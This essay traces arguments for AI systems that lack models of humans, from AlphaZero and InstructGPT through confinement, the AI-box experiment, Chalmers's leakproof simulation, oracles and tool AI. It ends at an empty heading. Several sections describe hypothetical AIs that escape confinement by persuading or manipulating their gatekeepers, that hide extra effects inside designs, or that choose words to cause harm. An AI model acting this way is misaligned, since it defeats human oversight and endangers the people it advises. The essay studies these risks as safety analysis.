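# The case for AI without models of humans and how it developed

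## What a human model is and why some would leave it out

A human model usually means any part of an AI system that represents how people think, judge or behave. Some AI safety researchers have argued that advanced AI would be safer without such models, or with very limited ones, so that it knew little or nothing about how people think. This proposal conflicts with how companies build today's AI assistants, which learn from human writing and from people's opinions of their answers. By contrast, one program learned the board game Go without any human examples.

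Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started from random moves and knew nothing except the rules. A neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move, plus a number v that estimates how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to choose moves. At the end of the game the rules settle the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

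l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards π, the probabilities the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters from growing large. Nothing in the formula refers to a person. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at Go than AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind program, and the finished version won 60 of 100 games against another predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. But *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

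*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early AI assistant, from GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests and to rank the model's own answers. A second network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. OpenAI then trained the assistant further to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. Like AlphaZero, InstructGPT relies on a learned score, but its score predicts what a person will like rather than who will win.

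Developers have since trained assistants on far more human material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text and more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts and captions. It also lists conversations with users who have not opted out, and examples of office work that OpenAI made with experienced professionals.

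### What counts as a human model

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) defined the term "human model" in a blog post, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. They observed that human values are hard to write down, so much safety research has the AI learn them indirectly, from what people say they want, what they do or what they approve of. A human model is any model learned this way, or any model of the process in people that produces those statements and choices. The term also covers models that imitate other parts of human thinking or behaviour without aiming to capture what anyone wants, such as a program that predicts where a beginner at chess will blunder.

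Their post also distinguishes what people actually want from how they check whether they are getting it. Actual preferences are what someone would want on reflection, and that person may not fully know them. Approval is a stand-in for those preferences, based on what looks good to someone with limited time and information. Kumar and Garrabrant count human models as models of approval, and their example is a very accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a predictor could always be right about people's answers and still be a poor guide to whether the outcome is good, since people say yes to things they later regret. InstructGPT's reward model is an existing example of such a predictor. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it reflects the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not equate those with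 human values in general.

That reward model is also explicit, because engineers chose to build it as a separate network with a known job. GPT-3, the language model underneath, was trained only to predict the next word. But people wrote most of the text, usually for other people to read, so a system that predicts it well has presumably learned a good deal about what people believe and how they argue. This is an implicit human model. It forms without anyone deciding to build it, and it is not a separate part that an engineer could remove.

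Implicit models can get in through the task as well as the training data. A city's transport plan is for people, so it is difficult even to state the problem without describing them. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that abstract puzzles, too, carry some information about whoever set them. By that standard even AlphaZero carries a very slight trace of people, because they invented Go and its rules presumably reflect what they enjoy. It is also possible to mistake a resemblance to human behavior for a human model. AlphaZero saw no human games, but during training it found, and often played, each of the twelve most popular human chess openings, a resemblance that came from chess itself.

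So it makes more sense to ask how much a system models people than whether it does. In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah suggested a scale from 0 to 10 (edited transcript in Bensinger, 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). Shah thought physics and engineering need little human modelling, while sales and marketing need a lot. The training material presumably matters too. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

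### Restricted kinds of AI, and the problem of saying what you want

Proposals to do without human models usually also limit what the AI is for. One such limit is to build an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warned that most oracles would have an incentive to use the content of their answers to manipulate the people who read them.

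A task-directed AI can act as well as talk. It carries out a series of orders from its users, each of which it can finish with limited effort. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, contrasts this with a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. The hope is that "cure cancer", with the conditions that no patients die and nothing else goes badly wrong, would be easier to convey to an AI than everything people value, though the entry still calls this smaller job difficult.

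Leaving out human models is difficult because of the specification problem, which is the problem of stating a task so that an AI that follows the statement exactly also does what people wanted. Go hardly has this problem, since the rules determine who has won. Most useful work has no such rule, and written objectives tend to leave out things people care about.

Alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, has mostly dealt with the specification problem by drawing on human judgement. In learning from human feedback, people compare samples of a system's behaviour, and the system is trained towards what they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to teach programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. Value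 learning, as defined in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI value learner*, aims at an AI that learns to predict human preferences while acting on its current understanding of them. Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2016 and 2017, trains an AI to learn from a human expert who has AI helpers, then uses the new AI as a helper in the next round. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has two AI systems argue before a human judge.

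Kumar and Garrabrant went through a similar list (amplification, debate, value learning and two related approaches) and found that the basic setup of each involved modelling humans. They allowed that some of the technical results might still apply if an algorithm replaced the person. But nearly all the safety work they knew of that had a concrete approach and next steps to try assumed a system that models people. Safety work without human models tended to be theoretical. They asked their colleagues to put more effort into this neglected kind of work, but did not claim to have shown that human models are a mistake.

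### The case in its simplest form

It is easier to deceive people if you know what mistakes they make, what they overlook and how they will react, so a system that does not understand people should be worse at it. Shah accepts this point, though he is more hopeful than Garrabrant about overseeing systems that do model people. He gives the example of an AI that tricks people into launching nuclear weapons, which seems less likely if the AI never learned very much about humans.

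Leaving out human models is a precaution against mistakes by the AI's makers, whether in the goals they gave it or in the code. The argument does not require the AI to be hostile from the start. The makers are more likely to discover a mistake if the system is bad at guessing what will satisfy them. The protection is only partial, because a system that knows chemistry and nothing about people can still do harm with chemistry, without needing to persuade anyone.

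An AI without a human model is also worse at knowing what people want. Suppose its users ask it to cure cancer. An AI with a good model of people could work out that patients want to survive the treatment, and that they would not want a drug that shrinks the tumour but destroys their memory. Without such a model, the users have to write all of that down and hope they have forgotten nothing, which is the specification problem again. But an AI that can make those guesses about patients could probably also guess which summary of the trial results would get a tired reviewer to sign. It is hard to see how to give an AI the first ability and be sure it lacks the second.

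Supporters of the idea have acknowledged its drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on an AI that is barred from modeling minds in any detail, calls the limit a very severe restriction and adds that most other safety problems would still need solving. Several later proposals are attempts to find work that an AI can do while knowing little about people and that is valuable enough to justify the restriction.

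### Timeline

- 1986: Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* raises the idea of confining very capable AI systems so that people can use what they produce in safety.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argues that confinement is impractical against a mind that thinks much faster than its keepers.
- 2002: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, writes up the AI-box experiment, in which a person plays a confined AI and tries to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Armstrong and colleagues cite it in their study of oracles ten years later.
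- 2014: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses confinement and treats oracles, genies (roughly, task-directed AIs) and sovereigns as separate types of advanced AI.
- Mid-2010s: Arbital describes the behaviorist genie, a task-directed AI that may represent minds only through an approved class of models.
- 2017: The first results on Atari games and simulated robots from human comparisons appear in June, and AlphaZero follows in December.
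- 2019: The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford publishes Drexler's report on AI services, which pictures advanced AI as many task-focused systems in place of one general agent. On 22 February Kumar and Garrabrant publish the explicit case against relying on human models.
- 2020: Evan Hubinger's overview of eleven proposals for safe advanced AI, published in May, includes STEM AI, a system trained and used only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics.
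- 2021: Garrabrant and Shah hold their recorded conversation in February, and the transcript comes out in August.
- 2022: OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT method in March.
- 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI reports that its work on the model's alignment began with the choice of pre-training data, the material a model learns from first, and ran through to the grading of its answers in later training.

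## Confined machines and the fear of persuasion, 1986 to 2002

The earliest proposals for living with very capable AI restricted what a machine could reach but not what it could know. Eric Drexler, an engineer known mainly for his ideas about nanotechnology, made one of them in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected machines smarter than people and thought they would be a threat, but argued that people could use them safely by confining them behind physical barriers or binding them with built-in rules, and then examining their results. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) summarises the proposal this way before attacking it.

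Vinge described Drexler's confined machine as I. J. Good's machine "with a dose of caution". Good, a British statistician, had written in the 1960s that a machine far cleverer than any person would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Drexler's barriers were meant to let people use such a machine without relying on it to be docile.

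In the same book, Drexler proposed a similar plan, the sealed assembler lab, for nanotechnology (building devices on the scale of molecules). The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, explains the reasoning on its website. A cubic micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) has room for millions of components, so a few cubic microns would make a large laboratory. To a device that small, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person, and a spark of static electricity would incinerate it. A researcher could therefore build anything inside.

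A wall like that works against devices. It would also make an AI safe if nothing came out, but an AI with no output would be useless. The trouble is that somebody has to read the AI's designs, proofs or advice and decide what to do.

### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in his essay, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home, with only a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's time, such a prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

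At that ratio, five years for the prisoner pass in about two and a half minutes outside. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner.

Vinge gives the prisoner an ordinary person's skills and only one advantage, speed. He calls this kind of mind "weak superhumanity", to separate it from a mind that is better as well as faster. But the prisoner is the reader, and so is a human who already knows what people want, what advice they find helpful and what they tend to overlook. Vinge doesn't list this knowledge as a premise, and his argument seems to need it. A few lines later he asks whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Neither that dog nor AlphaZero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself, would write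 helpful advice from the locked house. With a million times more time to think, AlphaZero would presumably just get better at Go.

Perhaps a capable machine could start out ignorant of its jailers and learn about them from the questions they sent in, a worry that the philosopher David Chalmers later discussed as information leaking into the box. Speed helps less with this than with thinking. If a jailer takes one minute to type a question, the machine experiences a wait of almost two years, with very little text to study in that time. It is unclear how much anyone could learn about people that way. A mind that thought better as well as faster might learn a lot, but Vinge's thought experiment is about one that is only faster.

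Another way out depends much less on understanding the jailers. The machine might give them a design that they cannot fully follow, and what they build from it might do more than they asked for. This mostly takes engineering skill, plus some idea of what the jailers will check. A machine that knew nothing about people would therefore have fewer ways out of its box, but it would still have some.

Vinge replied separately to Drexler's other suggestion, the built-in rules. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous machines. This is an early statement of the competitiveness cost, the usefulness or ability a developer gives up by choosing a safer design. The same objection applies to any later proposal that makes an AI safer by keeping it ignorant of something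 useful.

### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to settle a version of this argument with a role-play experiment. He introduces it with a short dialogue. One speaker wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that an AI smarter than any human would talk them into releasing it, however good the hardware is, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker cannot imagine this, since a person can always say no. They agree to meet in a private chat channel, where the second speaker will play the AI and the first will be the gatekeeper.

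Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002) listed two games in which he played the AI. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky would have to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if he failed to get out. Both reported that they had let the AI out. Yudkowsky later said that he had played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

The players in the first two games had agreed on only two rules, which were secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game, as a guide for anyone who wanted to try again. It restricts the person playing the AI as follows:

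- The player may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words does not count.
- Getting a dangerous blueprint or an internet connection out of the gatekeeper does not count either.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had kept to these limits in both earlier games. Within them, the player may argue in any way, including dishonestly.

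The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may resist by any means, such as bad logic, flat refusal or dropping out of character. The gatekeeper decides alone. If the gatekeeper asks to test the AI's cancer cure or inspect its code, the person playing the AI makes up the result. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

A reader of the mailing list where Yudkowsky announced this called the protocol ridiculous and asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final word on whether anyone broke the rules, and has to send the message announcing the release. This settles disputes over the result, but outsiders still can't learn from it why a gatekeeper gave in.

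Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because people who read one could say that they would never have fallen for that, whereas nobody can be sure of resisting an argument they have not seen. The secrecy also means that nobody else can check what happened. The gatekeeper might have let the AI out because the AI player made a good argument or read that particular person cleverly, or because the game seemed more interesting if the AI won. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to show how firm the person's resolve was.

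Three of the five games ended in release, and one release is enough to refute the claim that a person who has decided to keep the AI in will certainly succeed. The games are weak evidence of how often a release would happen. Even if they were a random sample of such conversations, which they were not, three releases would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky played the AI every time, and after the first two games his stated policy was to play only against people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine how an AI would persuade them. A gatekeeper who gave in lost money at most and endangered nobody, so a real guard would have much better reasons to refuse. A real AI might also be much better at persuasion than Yudkowsky. The games don't show which of these differences matters more, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

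The games also did not test an AI that lacked knowledge of people. Yudkowsky brought his knowledge of other people to each conversation, and it is hard to see how any human player could have avoided doing so.

### The reader as the weak point

Drexler thought the barrier was the main thing to get right. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, even a perfect barrier might not contain the AI, because the person at the screen can open it. One response is to strengthen the human safeguard, and most of the variants Yudkowsky suggested do this. In one, the AI has to convince a committee. In another, the gatekeeper is physically able to release the AI but isn't authorized to. None of his variants limits what the AI knows about people.

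Limiting what a confined machine knows about people follows fairly directly from the fear of persuasion. If the danger is that the machine will work out what its reader will agree to, then its knowledge of readers is part of the danger. Limiting that knowledge offers a second protection besides confinement, one that does not depend on the reader staying alert. Kumar and Garrabrant, who made the explicit case against human models in 2019, extended the worry to machines that manipulate people because of a bug.

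The conclusion depends on two guesses: that machines can be more persuasive than people, and that much of their advantage comes from knowing about the listener.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers have since tested both guesses on language models. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate in writing for ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent afterwards were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not clearly beat human opponents. The most relevant comparison here is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original paper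 reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Personal facts may have helped GPT-4, but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation had a small but real effect. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and measured their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. They tested three methods of personalisation, ranging from adding the participant's own explanation of their view to the model's instructions, to training on personal data.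 Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported results more favourable to personalisation. In their studies with 1,788 people, messages from ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on this question as conflicting.

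Another part of the 2025 study concerns knowledge of people in general rather than of one listener. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This predictor is a model of humans, much like the reward model in InstructGPT. It added 2.32 points for two openly available models, and raised the smaller one from about 6 points to about 9. For the leading commercial models the average gain was only 0.63 points.

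The newest large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing Vinge's premise about speed. It compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell to zero. The effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 by a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, but this would offer little protection against a confined AI, which needs to persuade its gatekeeper only once.

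The first guess looks right for written conversation, but the second looks doubtful if it means knowing the particular listener. It is harder to say whether general knowledge of people matters, because every model in these studies had learned from human writing. A fair comparison would need a model that had not, and presumably that model couldn't use language to argue.

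## Withholding information about people, 2008 to 2014

If a confined AI's knowledge of its readers is part of the danger, its makers could try to keep that knowledge from it. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed this in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York. By "singularity" he meant runaway growth of machine intelligence, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, reported the talk from the audience and listed its four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, no red pills, no external input, and go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill gets people out of the simulation they live in. Chalmers told his audience that "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in", whereas Drexler and Vinge had written about what might get out of the box.

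### A leakproof simulation

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the full argument the next year. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He suggested building the early systems inside a virtual world, where they cannot act on ours, and checking that they are benign before giving them more access. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

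1. A virtual world that lets nothing out is pointless. To be of any use, the AI has to have some effect on people, and at a minimum they have to observe it.
2. When people observe the virtual world, information leaves it and affects them.
3. The same people control the exit. They presumably have some way to connect the AI to the internet or give it a body, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on doing so.
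4. The AI can therefore get out by convincing them to release it. It might tell them how many lives it could save. An AI that understood human psychology would have many more options, and an AI++ could work out which messages would succeed.
5. It doesn't need a conversation to do this. An AI++ with access to human texts could easily model much of human psychology, and then behave inside its own world in whatever way would lead the observers to let it out.
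6. The makers therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They should not talk to the AI, and they should not give it information about people.

The point about texts matters most for the later debate, because it means that confining an AI includes controlling what it learns from. An AI that has read a library can still put its gatekeeper at risk, even if the gatekeeper never answers its messages. By this standard, a model trained on human writing, such as GPT-6 Astra, starts out with the information about people that Chalmers wanted to withhold.

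Chalmers argued only briefly that a superintelligence would persuade its keepers. He thought it could reverse-engineer human psychology, and he cited Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment in a footnote.

Some information about people gets in anyway, because they design the virtual world and leave traces of themselves in it. A simulated sun that rose every 86,400 steps, the number of seconds in a day on Earth, would be a clue. Chalmers advised removing such quirks, along with any hint that the world had a designer. Even then, he thought, an AI++ might find clues that its makers had missed, or plan an escape just in case somebody had designed its world. This last suggestion seems weaker than the rest of the argument, because a plan that has to work on any conceivable designer can't rely on what moves human beings in particular, such as pity or the hope of a cure.

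He concluded that a leakproof singularity is "an unattainable ideal", and that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world would almost certainly do so. He was more hopeful about AI and AI+, where he thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe the systems without giving them any control. "Minimize input" is the last of the seven maxims that sum up his advice.

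The first maxim on that list is to build human-based AI if possible, by emulating or enhancing human brains. An emulated brain would inevitably know something about human psychology, so Chalmers evidently did not think such knowledge was dangerous in every system. He expected human-based systems to share people's basic values. Withholding information was a precaution for systems whose values nobody had yet checked.

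It was also temporary. If the early systems turned out well, their makers would open limited communication and later give them bodies and access to their own code. If not, the makers could leave them in isolation or slow them down, but not switch them off, because Chalmers thought that would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious. Kumar and Garrabrant later asked about a harder case, in which the AI does useful work for people while staying ignorant of them.

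Readers raised objections in the comments on Wood's report. Martin Budden thought that an intelligence that evolved without any contact with people might be too alien to deal with, and would be likely to see them as its jailers. The commenter gwern doubted that the barrier would work in practice, because a virtual world able to grow an AI would need constant data and maintenance, and each repair would be another chance for information to get in. Budden's objection is more serious for the idea as a whole, because an AI that has never met people would have to start learning what they want after its abilities were already well developed.

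### How much a reasoner can infer from very little

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already questioned in 2008 whether limiting a machine's information would be effective against a superintelligence. His short story *That Alien Message* takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to change brightness by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that people on Earth see one change each second. People read the sequence as bits. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, and they receive no more for ten years.

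Scientists notice that the bits fall into groups of 32, and that each group resembles its neighbours. One surviving theory treats the bits as a flat picture of a world with five dimensions. The second picture is consistent with small movements in that world, and later pictures let physicists work out some of its laws. Thousands of years later, the pictures show tentacled aliens trying to teach the humans the word "rock". The humans conclude that they live in a simulation and that the aliens running it are not very bright. They study the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and eventually take over. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, who therefore think about 60 billion times faster.

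Yudkowsky was replying to people who say that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agreed that each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit still allows a great deal to be deduced from little data. In the best case, 33 bits are enough to pick out one person from everyone alive. Yudkowsky thought that even his imaginary civilisation came nowhere near the limit. He added that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

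*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, argues that this claim is wrong or at least misleading. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could register, so three frames could not show which theory was right. Yudkowsky had claimed only that the machine would have relativity on its list of hypotheses. The difference matters for escape plans, because a machine that had listed the right theory of the people confining it among a great many wrong ones would need some further contact with them to find out which to act on.

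In stating the limit, Yudkowsky also wrote that a bit carries no information about anything with which it is completely uncorrelated, which helps the case for withholding information. Measurements of fluid flow have very little to do with what a tired engineer finds persuasive, although the choice of measurements and units would reveal something. The humans in the story had much better evidence, because the pictures showed their keepers, who were deliberately trying to communicate and whose slow lessons revealed how they thought. The story therefore illustrates how far a strong reasoner might get from a small leak about its makers. It is much less clear that such a reasoner could infer human psychology from physics without such a leak.

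The prisoners in the story are also far faster than their keepers, who suspect nothing. The story supports Chalmers's pessimism about superintelligence, but it gives little reason to doubt that withholding information would hinder a system only somewhat more capable than people.

### Oracles that know one subject

Chalmers's simulated beings would be of limited use until someone let them out or at least began talking to them. An oracle, however, is meant to be useful while confined. It needs to know enough to answer questions, so withholding information makes it less useful from the first question.

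Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed this trade in *Thinking inside the box*, their 2012 study of oracles. They regarded some superhuman skills as more dangerous than others. One of their examples is an oracle that is extremely good at solving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but good at little else. Engineers could use it to design wings or pipes. It would have no representation of a gatekeeper and could communicate with one only through solutions to those equations.

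Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered withholding detailed knowledge of people from an oracle with broader abilities. This would make it harder for the oracle to manipulate whoever reads its answers. But they acknowledged that an oracle needs this knowledge to answer social and economic questions. Predicting how savers will react to a new tax, for example, requires some model of savers.

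How much an oracle's usefulness suffers from withholding information about people therefore depends heavily on the question. Answers about fluid flow lose almost nothing, while answers about economics lose most of what the user wanted. Many valuable questions fall in between. An oracle might be able to predict from chemistry alone whether a drug binds to a protein, but whether patients will keep taking the drug when it makes them feel sick is a question about people.

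Bostrom was more doubtful when he returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He discussed four ways to limit what an AI can do, listed in a summary by IEET, a technology think tank, as boxing, incentive design, stunting and tripwiring. Stunting means restricting an AI's intellectual abilities or its access to information, for instance by running it on slow hardware or giving it little data. Bostrom argued that an AI stunted too little might find a way to make itself more intelligent, but one stunted too much would be just ordinary software.

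Bostrom then argued that limiting a superintelligence's data to one narrow field, or giving it no data at all, would not guarantee safety. Its makers might give it no sensors and load its memory with nothing but peptide chemistry (peptides are short chains of the building blocks of proteins). Those data would still reflect which experiments people chose to do, what instruments they had and, more faintly, what sort of minds and societies would do chemistry that way. An AI with no data could still study its own code and circuits, which people designed.

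This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wanted a guarantee, but Bostrom did not estimate how much a mind could learn about chemists from their tables, and withholding information might still help a lot. Bostrom's machine has general intelligence and lacks only data, so it can reason about whatever scraps it finds. The fluid-flow oracle lacks general intelligence as well, which makes it look much safer, but it would be useful only for problems that somebody had already turned into the right equations. It is uncertain how much original science such a narrow system could do.

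*Superintelligence 13* (2014), an online reading group's notes for its session on this chapter of Bostrom's book, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. They do not provide a way to use its full ability safely, so a less careful developer's unrestricted AI could overtake the restricted one. Vinge made much the same complaint about built-in rules in 1993. The notes allow that the delay could still be useful while people look for something better.

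### Does an adviser have to predict its reader?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found that an AI needs a model of humans to answer questions about people. An exchange in 2012 raised the possibility that it needs one even to give advice on other subjects, because a person has to understand the advice.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the part about what he called tool AI. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It does not drive the car, and the user can ignore the route. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action A would do best on some measure P, given fixed data D. The agent then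 carries out A. The tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well.

Neither step of the tool's program involves maximising anything through what it displays, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect even a very intelligent tool to trick its users deliberately. He distinguished such a tool from the usual idea of an oracle, which he described as an agent that has its own goal and that people hope to control by trapping it in a box.

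Karnofsky did not propose withholding information about people from the tool. An earlier sketch of his, written in a mix of English and code, starts with a function that infers what the user wants from their request, which is a human model. In his design, safety comes from how the program uses its knowledge, and in particular from never choosing its words for their effect on the reader.

Yudkowsky doubted that a useful tool could avoid choosing its words in that way. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) he pointed to the display step, which Karnofsky had treated as routine. Suppose the AI recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a protein that cures cancer, and the user asks why. The honest answer may be a calculation that nobody can follow. After taking a dozen such answers on trust, the users require plans that they can understand. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would then have to "Model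 the user and the universe". It would predict what the user would believe after seeing each possible explanation, and choose among the explanations by how well those beliefs would match the universe.

A program that does this picks its messages for their predicted effect on a person, which Karnofsky's tool was never supposed to do. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, Viliam Bur, to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that reading this will lead the patient to commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. The reply is accurate, so a rule against false statements would not have helped.

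In the comments below the reply, Karnofsky made his proposal more precise using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run in full. A program would use Hutter's equation to calculate the best policy and then print it in readable form. Another part would answer questions, such as how the policy would affect a particular thing. Both the printing and the answering would follow fixed procedures, without selecting output for its effect on the reader. People would examine the output and adjust the program until the policies looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means.

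One of Yudkowsky's two main objections was that the inside of the machine might contain nothing readable to print. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations, and nothing guarantees that these explanations involve objects or events a person would recognise. For other designs, he thought it possible, though hard at the least, to translate the machine's thoughts without reasoning about what people understand.

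His other objection applies even if the translation is perfect. Suppose someone wants to get their grandmother out of a burning house and has two plans, one of which would destroy her music collection. An AI that does not know that people value music has no reason to mention this. It could report every consequence, but the list would never end. To give a short and useful answer, the AI needs some idea of what the person cares about.

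Karnofsky answered that ordinary software already copes with both problems. Nobody could follow a dump of the calculations inside Google Maps, but the route on the screen makes its prediction and much of the reasoning behind it clear. Yudkowsky did not accept the comparison and offered as a counterexample the algorithm that won a Netflix film-recommendation contest. It combined 107 methods, and he thought it would be considerably harder to find out why it made a given recommendation. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out, and neither man persuaded the other.

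Google Maps doesn't need to predict what its readers care about, because its designers already knew that drivers care about distance and time and built the display around them. A fixed display should also work for a fluid-flow oracle, since engineers know that they want pressures and speeds. It becomes less reliable as the advice grows more open-ended, because the designers can't list in advance everything a reader might care about. Karnofsky's question-and-answer routine helps only if the user thinks to ask about the music, so the specification problem recurs in deciding what to report instead of what to instruct.

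An adviser can therefore do without a model of its reader in fields where people have already decided what they need to be told. Elsewhere it probably needs to know something about what people value, which is different from knowing what will persuade them. Yudkowsky's list of things a designer should understand includes the separate risk of an AI that thinks about how its watcher thinks. InstructGPT is very different from Karnofsky's fixed display, because a reward model shaped the wording of its every answer.

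### Simulated worlds without computers

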